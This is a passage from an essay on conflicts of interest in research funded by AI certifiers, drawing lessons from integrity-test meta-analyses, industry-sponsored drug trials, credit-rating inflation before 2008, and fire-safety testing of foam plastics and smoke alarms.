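Ones and colleagues replied that the 2012 analysis used only part of the available evidence and counted some scales that were not integrity tests. They objected to how it handled a common distortion. Employers mostly hire people with good scores, so researchers rarely see how low scorers would have performed, and the test looks weaker than it is. Ones and colleagues also argued that the publishers' higher figure likely had explanations other than bias. In a separate reply, the publishers' side questioned how the analysis coded past studies and why it excluded several kinds of evidence, such as laboratory experiments and comparisons of whole workplaces before and after testing began.

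Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that their question was how well the tests predict the behaviour of individual workers. Only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their criteria for answering it.

Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared the two analyses on the most demanding kind of study, in which researchers test real applicants, wait to see how they behave once hired, and do not rely on the workers' own accounts. This is sensible because an applicant who wants a job may answer differently from an employee who already has one. The simple comparison of .27 with .12 does not account for such differences in study design. If publishers and outsiders tend to study different people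 in different ways, those choices may explain some of the gap.

The choice of outcome measure can affect a study's result even more than who did the study. For theft and other harmful behaviour at work, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that integrity tests had a validity of .42 when workers reported their own misconduct, .15 when researchers used employers' records, and .11 when other people reported it. A test publisher could therefore get a higher figure without any dishonesty by using workers' own reports.

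Test publishers could also leave disappointing studies unpublished. McDaniel, Rothstein and Whetzel (2006) examined the evidence published by four test vendors and found signs of this at some of them. It does not seem to be a general problem in research on work and organisations. *Revisiting the file drawer problem in meta-analysis* (Dalton, Aguinis and colleagues, 2012) compared 1,002 correlations from published articles with 1,224 from doctoral dissertations, which report many results that never reach a journal. The averages were almost identical, at .2270 and .2279. But doctoral students usually have no product to sell, so this result is only mildly reassuring about companies that do.

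The publishers' figures probably partly reflect their financial interest in the tests, but nobody has measured how much. The incentive may be stronger for an AI certifier, because an employer who buys an integrity test wants it to find dishonest applicants, whereas a developer who buys a certificate mainly wants to pass.

### Drugs and medical devices

The evidence from medicine covers far more studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), from the medical evidence review organisation Cochrane, reviewed 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

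Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked. The review's summary gives only the ratio, but if, for illustration, 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would (margin of error about 59 to 69). Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, which would mean 67 against 50. The review had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the result was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

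Lundh and colleagues then checked whether the sponsored trials were done less well. Sponsored trials did about as well as the others on the usual signs of quality, including assigning patients to treatments at random, keeping track of them afterwards and avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

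The gap must therefore come from something outside these checks, which assess whether a trial answered its question properly. A sponsor can influence the choice of question, for example by choosing a placebo as the comparison. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other sources of bias that the reviewers identified, including how researchers analyse the data and the "spin" they put on their conclusions.

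Another possible explanation is that companies are good at picking drugs. If they pay for large trials only after early results look promising, their trials should succeed more often without any bias. This may account for part of the gap. But the review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. The ratio was 0.83, so if conclusions and results agreed in 80 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 66 of every 100 sponsored ones. Skill at picking drugs cannot easily explain this, because a better drug would improve the results and the conclusions together. However, only six papers measured this agreement.

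Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias. That is somewhat stronger than the review's grades for the quality of the evidence, which were moderate for results and low for conclusions. I think the gap in medicine is well established, but its exact size is uncertain. It may also be larger in other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times more likely than unsponsored ones to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion.

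More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with a public protocol (the detailed study plan) favoured the sponsor about as often as trials without one. Highly cited trials are probably more likely than others to report a success, so these percentages would be too high for trials in general.

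### When the sponsor wants to know the truth

A sponsor's money does not always raise the benefits a study reports. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry sponsorship.

A plausible reason is that animal studies help a company decide whether to pay for trials in people. If the animal results are too optimistic, the company may spend a great deal on a drug that fails, so it has reason to want accurate results. Once a drug is on sale, the company has reason to want optimistic results, because their main effect is to bring in customers.

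Even the animal studies contained some spin, though. Of the 19 studies with some industry money, 18 drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 independent studies. The difference is just small enough that it could be due to chance.

An assurance provider's interest in learning about a test's flaws may depend on how far it has committed to the test. While it is still choosing which test to develop, it would want to know that one misses dangerous faults, because it could still switch cheaply. Once it has trained staff, signed up customers and put its name on the test, the same finding would be expensive. If this is right, research that a provider commissions before it starts selling certificates deserves more trust than research it commissions afterwards. No study of certifiers has checked this.

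Companies that sell genetic tests are comparable to certifiers because they sell a test and not a treatment. They pay for "decision impact" studies, which examine whether a test result changes what a doctor decides to do. These studies can help persuade insurers to pay for the test. *Industry involvement in evidence production for genomic medicine* maps who writes and funds them, and reports that industry support is growing. It does not compare the findings of sponsored and independent studies, so it gives no estimate of bias. But the choice of outcome matters, because a test can change many decisions without improving any of them. A certifier could similarly show that buyers trust its certificate without showing that certified AI systems cause fewer accidents.

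### Which questions sponsors pay for

Comparing the results of studies cannot show whether sponsors influenced which studies were done. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed the research on this influence in 2018 and found 36 articles, covering industries from tobacco to mining. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour questions about things it can sell, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Drug and device makers paid for research on drugs and devices. Food companies favoured research on single nutrients over research on whole diets, since a company can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it.

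Seven more articles drew on companies' internal documents, which are better evidence of intent. These articles describe how companies set research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, then spread those agendas through conferences and committees. The remaining ten reported researchers' experiences and opinions. Researchers had mixed views on whether industry should help set the agenda, and their views tended to match whether they accepted industry money.

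The documents probably show sponsors at their worst, because most come from industries that ended up in court or under investigation. Not every comparison finds a skew. The topics of long-term studies of diet and health did not differ significantly by funding source, although few of those studies disclosed any money from food companies.

Sponsors' preference for questions that could lead to a product should carry over to assurance providers more readily than the drug results do, because it requires only that the sponsor have something to sell. Bias towards favourable findings depends on what the sponsor hopes a study will show, which is not always obvious for a certifier. A certifier has good reason to pay for research on a test it could offer, and much less reason to fund research on whether a free checklist, a legal ban or a stricter design rule would prevent more harm than any test.

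### Audit firms and audit research

Financial auditors have paid for research on auditing for about half a century. The accounting firm Peat Marwick, now part of KPMG, began a programme of grants to academics in 1976. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, also gives research grants. These funders sell audits or represent firms that do, so they seem to resemble AI assurance providers more closely than any drug company does.

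No published study seems to compare the findings of audit research that the firms funded with those of other audit research, so the lack of a measured effect is not evidence that funding has no effect.

It would not be very hard to test whether sponsorship affects the findings of research on auditing. Studies disagree on whether consulting fees bias auditors, and audit firms have a lot of money at stake in the answer. A researcher could sort those studies by funder and check whether the ones with audit-firm funding more often found no bias. The main difficulty would be finding enough studies of each kind and identifying grants that the papers do not mention.

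### Industry money in AI research

The newest work on AI and social media has mostly counted ties to industry, and it offers much less evidence on whether those ties change results.

The most thorough count of industry ties is by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and checked whether each author had recently been funded by, worked for or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found a tie for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have discovered one from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

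This count includes ties as slight as having written a paper with a company employee, so 49% is not the share of papers that companies paid for. It also misses many ties. When the researchers compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, the records included only 14% of the years in which the editors had received company money. A similar count for assurance providers would probably have the same problem, and disclosure statements alone would give a poor picture of who funds AI safety testing.

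Papers with industry ties were also unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. A company that wanted users to get the blame would prefer this pattern. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot show definitively that industry redirected the field. Company partners may have been most useful to scientists who already studied users' behaviour.

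Research that is independent of companies can neglect the same questions as corporate research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers on generative AI dealt with the risks of using it in high-risk areas such as medicine.

Company-funded work also gets more attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Bak-Coleman and colleagues similarly found that industry-connected papers had about twice the impact of other papers, including more references in policy documents. This may be because companies support better-equipped or already famous scientists.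 Whatever the reason, a standards committee is more likely to come across the sponsored work.

There is less evidence on results, and most of it concerns developers who measure their own models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can search or compare it. These models' scores depend on the wording of the instruction that goes with the text. When the researchers tried many reasonable wordings, most of the published scores were above the middle of the range those wordings produced. A developer can produce this pattern unintentionally by reporting the score from whichever wording worked best during development.

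Outsiders could correct such scores, but *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download, included a third-party evaluation. Outsiders who do test a model often get substantially lower scores than its developer reported, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

That report also describes a case in which the sponsor paid for the test itself. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for AI models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and it became public on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. A developer with access to the answers could train on them, and people could not judge that risk while the funding was secret, though none of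 this shows that the score was wrong.

A certifier that funds a benchmark has no model of its own to promote, but it could give the questions in advance to developers who pay for its advice.

*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled studies of AI software that finds broken bones in X-rays and compared the results by funding source. In the four studies with industry funding, the software found 94 of every 100 fractures, compared with 89 in the 11 others. But it also flagged 14 of every 100 people without a fracture, versus 10 in the others. Both differences could be due to chance, so the review gives little sign that funding improved the results. With only four funded studies, though, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

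### Applying the numbers to a certifier

The drug figures describe sponsors who want their product to look good. A certifier's product is its test, so the figures should not be used to predict how often it will pass a dangerous AI system. The relevant worry is that studies it pays for will make the test look more accurate or more necessary than it is. The best evidence for that worry comes from integrity tests, and the dispute over them is unresolved.

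Suppose nevertheless that the bias is as large for certifiers as for drug makers, so that sponsored studies are 1.34 times as likely as independent ones to reach a favourable conclusion. Suppose also that half of all independent studies of any coffee pot test would recommend it. The certifier pays for 12 studies of test A, the cheap one, while independent scientists do four studies of A and four of B. About 8 of the certifier's 12 studies will recommend A, and two of the four independent studies of each test will recommend that test. The standards committee will therefore find about 10 studies that recommend A and 2 that recommend B.

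Without bias, 6 of the certifier's 12 studies would have recommended A, and the totals would have been 8 for A and 2 for B. The bias therefore accounts for two of the eight studies by which A leads. The other six are there because somebody paid for 12 more studies of A than of B. A careful committee would compare proportions, 10 out of 16 for A with 2 out of 4 for B, but it might still hesitate to choose B on the strength of four studies. Better conduct and reporting could reduce A's lead by at most two studies, and reducing it further would require somebody to pay for more research on B.

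## Credit ratings: what happened when issuers paid

Studies of drugs and employment tests compare research funded by the seller with research the seller did not fund. Credit ratings allow a sharper comparison, because one agency began charging the companies it rated while a rival that already did so was rating the same bonds. The agencies also wrote their own criteria, so their history offers evidence on how customers' money affects both individual ratings and the methods behind them.

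### From investors' fees to issuers' fees

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A credit rating is a grade for how likely the borrower, or issuer, is to repay it. The grades run from AAA through AA, A and BBB to the speculative or "junk" grades, and end at D, for default. The rating agency Fitch estimated that 0.19% of AAA corporate bonds default within ten years, compared with 3.74% of BBB bonds and 27.67% of B bonds, according to figures reproduced in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009).

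Investors paid for the first ratings. In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most listed railroad bonds. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors then demanded a higher yield to hold it. The grades had no regulatory force, so investors must have found them informative.

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Historians usually give two reasons. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a rating manual that only one of them had bought, the same problem that discourages coffee drinkers from paying for safety tests. The Penn Central railroad also went bankrupt in 1970, which frightened lenders and made companies more willing to pay for ratings that would reassure them.

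Under the new issuer-pays model, anyone could see the ratings for free. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in April 2011 after a two-year inquiry, compares this model to a house sale in which the seller hires the appraiser on the buyer's behalf.

### S&P's switch in 1974

For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this difference as a natural experiment in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, comparing the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's grades were higher than S&P's until July 1974, when S&P began charging issuers. S&P's grades then rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy or in a company's finances would not explain this, because it should have affected both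 agencies' grades.

S&P's grades rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more reason to want a better grade. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year.

The study convincingly shows the direction of the effect, but it does not establish that S&P's new grades were wrong. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, or issuers may have given it better information once they were paying. Neither possibility easily explains why grades rose only for the bonds with more at stake. The effect was also small, and it concerned ordinary company bonds, which the agencies had been grading for decades.

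### How risky loans become AAA securities

The agencies had much more discretion over securities built from mortgages and other loans, because their assumptions determined how much of a product could be rated AAA.

A bank builds such a security by pooling many loans and selling claims on the pool in slices, called tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. The junior slice loses money first, then the middle or "mezzanine" slice, then the senior slice. If the pool contains bonds, company loans or slices of other pools, bankers call the product a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO.

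Coval and colleagues give the example of two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. If the defaults are unrelated, both bonds default only 1% of the time, so a senior slice that loses money only when both default is a tenth as risky as either bond. If the bonds always default together, the slice is as risky as the bonds.

The same reasoning limits the size of the AAA slice. In a hypothetical pool of ten $100,000 loans, each loan has a 10% chance of default, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. A slice qualifies as AAA if its chance of losing any money is at most 1%, a far looser limit than the agencies used. In the table, the chance of a downturn is one in ten.

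| Assumption about defaults | Correlation | Losses the lower slices must absorb | Largest AAA slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | $400,000 | 60% |
| Each loan has a 28% risk in a downturn, 8% otherwise | 0.04 | $500,000 | 50% |
| Each loan has a 55% risk in a downturn, 5% otherwise | 0.25 | $700,000 | 30% |
| All default together or none does | 1 | $1,000,000 | 0% |

Each loan has a 10% overall risk of default in every row. Only the assumption about how defaults cluster changes, and it can halve the AAA slice or eliminate it. The bank would prefer the assumption in the top row, because investors accept less interest on AAA securities. But if the agency approved a 60% slice on that assumption and the loans really behaved as in the row with a correlation of 0.25, it would estimate the risk to the slice's buyers at less than 0.2%, when the true risk was about 7%.

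Richard Gugliada, the former head of S&P's CDO group, told Senate investigators that S&P had set correlated defaults at 30 out of 100 for corporate bonds and 40 out of 100 for mortgage securities. With hindsight, he thought the mortgage figure should have been 80 or 90.

Banks made the problem worse by buying mezzanine slices of mortgage securities, pooling them and slicing the new pool in turn. In a simulation by Coval and colleagues, raising the correlation within each original pool from 20% to 40% lowered the senior slice of an ordinary CDO from AAA into the A range. The same increase lowered the mezzanine slice of a CDO made from other CDOs' mezzanine slices from AAA into the B range, which is junk.

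On 10 July 2007, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds and S&P put another $7.35 billion under review (Center for Public Integrity, *Credit rating industry dodges reforms despite role in financial meltdown*, 2014). Thousands more downgrades followed. Senate investigators concluded that these sudden mass downgrades were, perhaps more than any other event, "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2011).

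### Who built the models

The agencies did most of the research behind these ratings themselves. They collected records of past defaults, chose the assumptions, published their methods in their own reports and wrote software such as S&P's CDO Evaluator and Fitch's VECTOR. Some of the mathematics came from finance theorists and the bank J. P. Morgan, but the agencies decided how to apply it to ratings.

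The rating agencies also gave their rating software to the banks. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) studies how one agency used its model. An earlier version of the paper explains that CDO designers often knew the probable rating before they asked for one, so they could adjust a pool until it only just passed.

University researchers had a smaller part. Salmon's *Can Ratings Agencies be Fixed?* mentions that the Stanford finance professor Darrell Duffie sat on Moody's Academic Research Committee. Duffie thought that better modelling and clearer thinking could solve the agencies' problems. He objected that Moody's should never have considered one exotic product ratable. An agency paid for each rating has little reason to conclude that a product can't be rated, and a certifier may be similarly reluctant to decide that nobody can yet test a certain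 kind of AI system.

Agencies have also hired academics as experts. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, discloses that S&P paid James as an expert in litigation over its ratings of structured products, and states that this did not affect the paper. This financial tie is different from a grant to develop a rating method.

### Pressure on the criteria

The Senate investigators found that customers influenced the criteria as well as individual ratings. In a 2004 email, S&P managers planned a meeting about "adjusting criteria" for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In 2005 Frank Parisi, a research director at S&P, wrote that having to "massage" the numbers for risky loans "to preserve market share" had delayed the release of a new mortgage model by months. In another email, he warned that changing criteria to win a deal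 was putting the whole business at risk.

Banks could threaten to use other rating agencies. In 2006 a UBS banker told S&P that a stricter model would kill S&P's residential mortgage business and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch. Analysts at both S&P and Moody's sometimes granted an exception for one deal, and a banker would then cite it as a precedent in the next. Moore and colleagues describe auditors' small concessions growing in much the same way.

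Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 shows how this could work. S&P analysts complained that the UBS banker refused to model the cash flows according to their criteria, and an S&P director predicted that deals like it were unlikely to perform. One slice failed S&P's test by a hundredth of a percentage point, although an analyst had "tried a lot of ways" to make it pass. After another day's work, the analysts found a mistake that had made their model too strict, and the slice passed. The mistake may have been genuine, but analysts who are trying to make a deal pass have less reason to look for mistakes that make the model too lenient. S&P rated the top three slices AAA in April 2007, and by the end of January 2010 it rated all nine D (default).

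The investigators also found that the agencies had neglected research. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, while lenders were making many more high-risk loans. S&P bought data on about 640,000 loans in 2002 and 2.9 million in 2005, but told the investigators that it got no results it could use in its model before 2006. The 2002 data, for example, implied that adjustable-rate loans were less likely to default than fixed-rate loans, which S&P found implausible.

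Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings until 2005, gave a different explanation. He testified that S&P's analysts had developed better methods but that management would not commit the resources to update the model. S&P often rated 92% or more of the market, so improving the model "would not add to S&P's revenues". At Moody's, Gary Witt worked nights and weekends on a better treatment of correlation because rating deals took up the working week. Moody's adopted part of his proposal in 2005.

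Emails alone cannot show how often commercial pressure changed a rating, because investigators tend to publish the most damaging ones they find. Griffin and Tang note that the SEC, the US markets regulator, examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers.

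### Ratings above the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang looked for the effect in the ratings themselves. They obtained data from one of the three big agencies, which they do not name, on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, the agency's model estimated a loss so large that the pool had almost no chance of exceeding it. For a seven-year AAA rating, Fitch defined "almost no chance" as 0.08%. If the estimated loss was 30% of the pool, the other 70% could be rated AAA under the model.

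The agency usually approved a larger AAA share than its model supported. In the 2009 version of the paper, Griffin and Tang calculated that the actual share was on average 12.1 percentage points larger, and that 84% of the differences were upward. The agency added the most to the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model, the average rose from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest, the agency added almost nothing, and the average share was 85.3%.

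An agency can have good reasons to depart from its model, such as a CDO's experienced manager or insurance against some losses. But these features did not explain the adjustments, and the CDOs that received larger upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

The agency also departed from its stated standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of its AAA-rated CDOs met its limit for AA but not for AAA. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the average AAA slice would have earned BBB. Only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings remained at the end of July 2009.

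These results do not show why the agency made the adjustments. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which is evidence that competition played a part. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than those rated by only one, even though investors paid extra for the second rating. If banks had simply shopped for the more generous agency, approval by both should have been a sign of safety.

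### The agencies' defence

The best defence of the agencies is that they made an honest mistake about housing. Their data on subprime loans, which went to people with poor credit records, came mostly from years when house prices were rising, so it showed little about what would happen if prices fell nationwide. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) finds evidence that banks shopped for ratings, but also that the agencies misjudged in their models how defaults would cluster in a weak economy. Of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008, 64% were of securities backed by first mortgages or home equity loans. That concentration suggests a shared mistake about housing more than equal leniency towards every customer.

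The agencies' mistakes also hurt the agencies themselves. Shares in Moody's and in S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70% between January 2007 and January 2009. But an honest mistake can still involve a conflict of interest, because a company that profits from a mistake has less reason to look for it. According to Raiter, S&P had a way to find its mistake sooner but did not fund it.

Investors wanted high ratings too. Regulations used ratings to limit what banks, insurers and pension funds could buy or hold, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that these rules put pressure on the agencies to inflate ratings. A fund manager who needed an AAA security might well prefer the one that paid the most interest, even if it barely deserved the rating.

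Making investors pay would not remove every conflict. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades help investors who want more interest without having to hold more capital against the risk.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) goes further and argues that issuer-pays gives a stronger and less biased signal than ratings that investors or governments pay for. It correctly notes that even among mortgage securities, those with lower ratings defaulted more often. But ranking securities in the right order is a weak test, because an investor who buys AAA securities also needs the level of risk to be right.

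The record in corporate bonds is much better. Between 1920 and 2008, about 88% of AAA corporate ratings were unchanged a year later. But commercial ties seem to matter even here. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied two shareholders that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Moody's rated companies more favorably than S&P did when those shareholders had important investments in them. Neither study involves failures on the scale of 2007, perhaps because a company's accounts and a long record of defaults leave agencies less room for discretion.

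### What happened to the remedies

After the crisis, the SEC required agencies to disclose more about their methods and past performance. It also required them to arrange for banks to give competing agencies the information behind a structured product, so that those agencies could publish ratings nobody had ordered. Few did, because nobody was paying them for the work. Rules adopted in 2014 barred people who sell ratings from helping to decide them or to develop the methods. These rules remove some direct pressure, but analysts still know who pays, and managers still decide how much to spend on better models.

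The most ambitious proposal would have stopped banks from choosing who rated their products. In May 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a board assign a rating agency to each new structured product. The final Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, instead told the SEC to study the idea. The SEC's study, published in December 2012, recommended no particular system but suggested a public discussion, which took place in 2013. In a June 2014 headline, the Center for Public Integrity described the industry as having dodged reform.

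Having a board assign agencies to issuers would have made the UBS banker's threat to leave S&P useless. But it would not have corrected the rating method, including its assumptions about correlation, and the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse for AI auditors has the same limitation. An agency with guaranteed work might have spent even less on research unless the board rewarded accuracy.

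At the time of the crisis, a statute also barred the SEC, the agencies' main regulator, from overseeing the substance of their methods, and Dodd-Frank kept that restriction. The restriction keeps politicians from dictating grades, but it also meant that the SEC could not correct a model or demand a better method. Raiter's testimony, *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), listed the lack of SEC oversight among the causes of the agencies' failure.

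Competition from an agency with a different source of income may have worked better. In a 2014 study in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Han Xia found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to companies' credit risk after Egan-Jones began rating the same companies. Egan-Jones may have its own bias, as Fazeli found, but investors could compare S&P's grades with those of an agency that did not depend on issuers. An AI certifier might similarly become more careful if an insurer or a large buyer published its own tests of the same systems.

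### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI certifiers have much in common with rating agencies. Developers usually choose and pay their certifier, and a company such as UL Solutions or AIUC can write the criteria it applies. AIUC's co-founder has argued that the insurance side of the business makes the comparison misleading. A developer that fails one certifier's test may be able to press for an exception or try another certifier. AI agents are also new, as subprime loans were, so nobody has much data on how they fail in bad conditions or whether many would fail at once. If laws require certificates, buyers may care more about whether a product has one than about what it measures, as some investors did with AAA ratings.

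However, a bad rating is easier to expose than a bad AI certificate. When a bond defaults, the date and amount are recorded. Griffin and Tang could compare the model, the rating and later downgrades for 916 products. Nobody has a comparable record of harm from certified and uncertified AI systems, so a lenient AI test could stay in use longer.

The most important difference is that the agencies developed their methods mostly in-house. Their history is therefore strong evidence that clients' money can affect a provider's criteria, but it provides very little evidence about what happens when a provider pays university scientists. It does not show whether outside researchers would have defended or corrected a convenient correlation assumption.

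The credit rating case shows a risk in leaving research to the provider's own staff. Raiter and Witt needed their employers' approval to use a better method, and S&P already had most of the market without one. A university team with a certifier's grant could publish a better method even if the certifier declined to adopt it, as long as the contract protected the team's right to publish.

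## Product testing laboratories and standards bodies that funded their own evidence

Industries that make or test ordinary products offer more evidence than the rating agencies do about research that a provider pays for and publishes. For foam plastics, smoke alarms, 3D printers and certified fish, it is possible to trace who paid for research and what followed, although the record is much better for some than for others. In a fifth case, which involved no research money, members of an engineering committee used a safety code to help one member's company.

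### Foam plastics

In the early 1970s, many American buildings had rooms lined with plastic foam that contained fire retardants. Makers sold some of these foams as "self-extinguishing" based on small tests in which a technician held a flame to a sample, took it away, and watched whether the sample stopped burning. According to *Center for Fire Research in the 70s*, part of a history of fire research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the foams also passed ASTM E84, the standard test for interior finishes, published by the standards body ASTM. Several rooms lined with these foams later burned disastrously.

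Americans' use of plastics grew from 3.5 billion pounds in 1955 to about 18 billion in 1970, according to a report by the chemist Tom Anyos of the research institute SRI for the industry's trade association, the Society of the Plastics Industry. Anyos forecast that it would reach about 50 billion pounds by 1980. Building products and furniture were among the growing uses.

In 1973 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against the trade association, foam manufacturers and ASTM. Materials Engineering reported the commission's position under the headline *FTC Says Plastics Are a Serious Fire Hazard* (1973). The dispute ended the following year in a settlement, with orders that required a hazard alert to the products' users, according to Building Official and Code Administrator's *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC* (1974). The trade association and ASTM also agreed to change the disclaimers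 that accompanied flammability claims.

The settlement also created a research fund. The Polyurethane Foam Association (PFA), which represents foam makers, says the industry committed $5 million over five years. It dates the decree to 1972, which must be a mistake, since the FTC did not act until 1973. At $1 million a year, the fund was about half the size of the National Science Foundation's fire research programme at the time, so it was large for such a small field.

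The manufacturers paid into the fund but did not run it. Twenty-five of them signed the agreement that set up the Products Research Committee as a free-standing charitable trust. Its members came from industry, testing agencies, government and universities. The chairman, John Lyons, also headed the government's Center for Fire Research. The committee had to find out why the existing tests had failed, whether anyone could fix them, and whether foams needed new ones.

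The main explanation was that the tests did not reproduce a fire in a room. A small sample on a bench loses much of its heat to its surroundings. In a room lined with foam, the burning walls and ceiling radiate heat at each other, so every surface burns faster. A retardant that stops a small flame may do very little in a room fire. Similarly, an AI model could behave well when a tester questions it on its own but badly once a customer connects it to other software.

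Building codes now require makers either to cover foam plastics with a safer material or to pass a test with a substantial fire in one corner of a full-size room. Researchers at the University of California developed a standard room test with a grant from the Center for Fire Research. William Parker, a scientist at the centre, helped them add a way to measure the fire's heat.

That heat had been difficult to measure because older methods relied on how much the fire warmed the passing air, and much of the heat escaped as radiation. While working on the E84 test, Parker had found that most materials release nearly the same amount of heat for each gram of oxygen they use. For synthetic polymers, this is 13 kilojoules, give or take 4%. A laboratory can therefore calculate the heat by collecting the exhaust and measuring how much oxygen is missing. A fire that uses 100 grams of oxygen a second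 gives off about 1.3 megawatts, whatever mixture of plastics is burning. *Fire Science*, another chapter of the NIST history, records that the technique became the basis for several national and international standards.

Lyons and the other members also published the fund's 213-page final report in April 1980, and Robertson (1981), in *Fire research on cellular plastics*, told readers how to get a free copy. The industry's money also started the Center for Fire Research's grants programme in 1975. The programme began receiving public money a year later and went on to train many of the country's fire scientists.

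The harm came from a test that was too small, and foam makers gained from it for as long as buyers believed the result. The same industry later paid for useful research that it did not control. The committee explained why its funders' products burned so badly, and building codes now restrict how builders use them. This supports taking industry money under strict rules, although the circumstances were unusual because by 1974 the fires had made the danger hard to deny and the manufacturers were paying to settle a case.

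The arrangement had its own conflict of interest, because Lyons chaired a committee that gave some of its money to the government bureau where he ran the fire research. The account of the committee's success also comes largely from that bureau, which later became NIST. It includes no estimate of how many fires or deaths the new rules prevented. Still, the change in the building codes is much stronger evidence of influence than a count of papers would be.

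### Smoke alarms

Foam furniture also created a problem for smoke alarms. Most home alarms use one of two sensors. An ionisation alarm uses a weak radioactive source to charge the air so that it carries a small electric current, and sounds when smoke reduces that current. It responds best to the tiny particles from a flaming fire. A photoelectric alarm shines a light inside a chamber and sounds when smoke scatters it onto a sensor. It is better at detecting the larger particles from a smouldering fire, such as one started by a cigarette on a sofa.

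Some fire officers and safety campaigners argued that ionisation alarms sounded too late in smouldering fires but could still pass UL 217, the American standard for home smoke alarms. UL 217's test fires mainly burned wood, paper and a flammable liquid, while people increasingly furnished their homes with synthetic materials. The choice of test smoke matters a great deal in this dispute because an alarm could react promptly to burning wood but slowly to smouldering foam.

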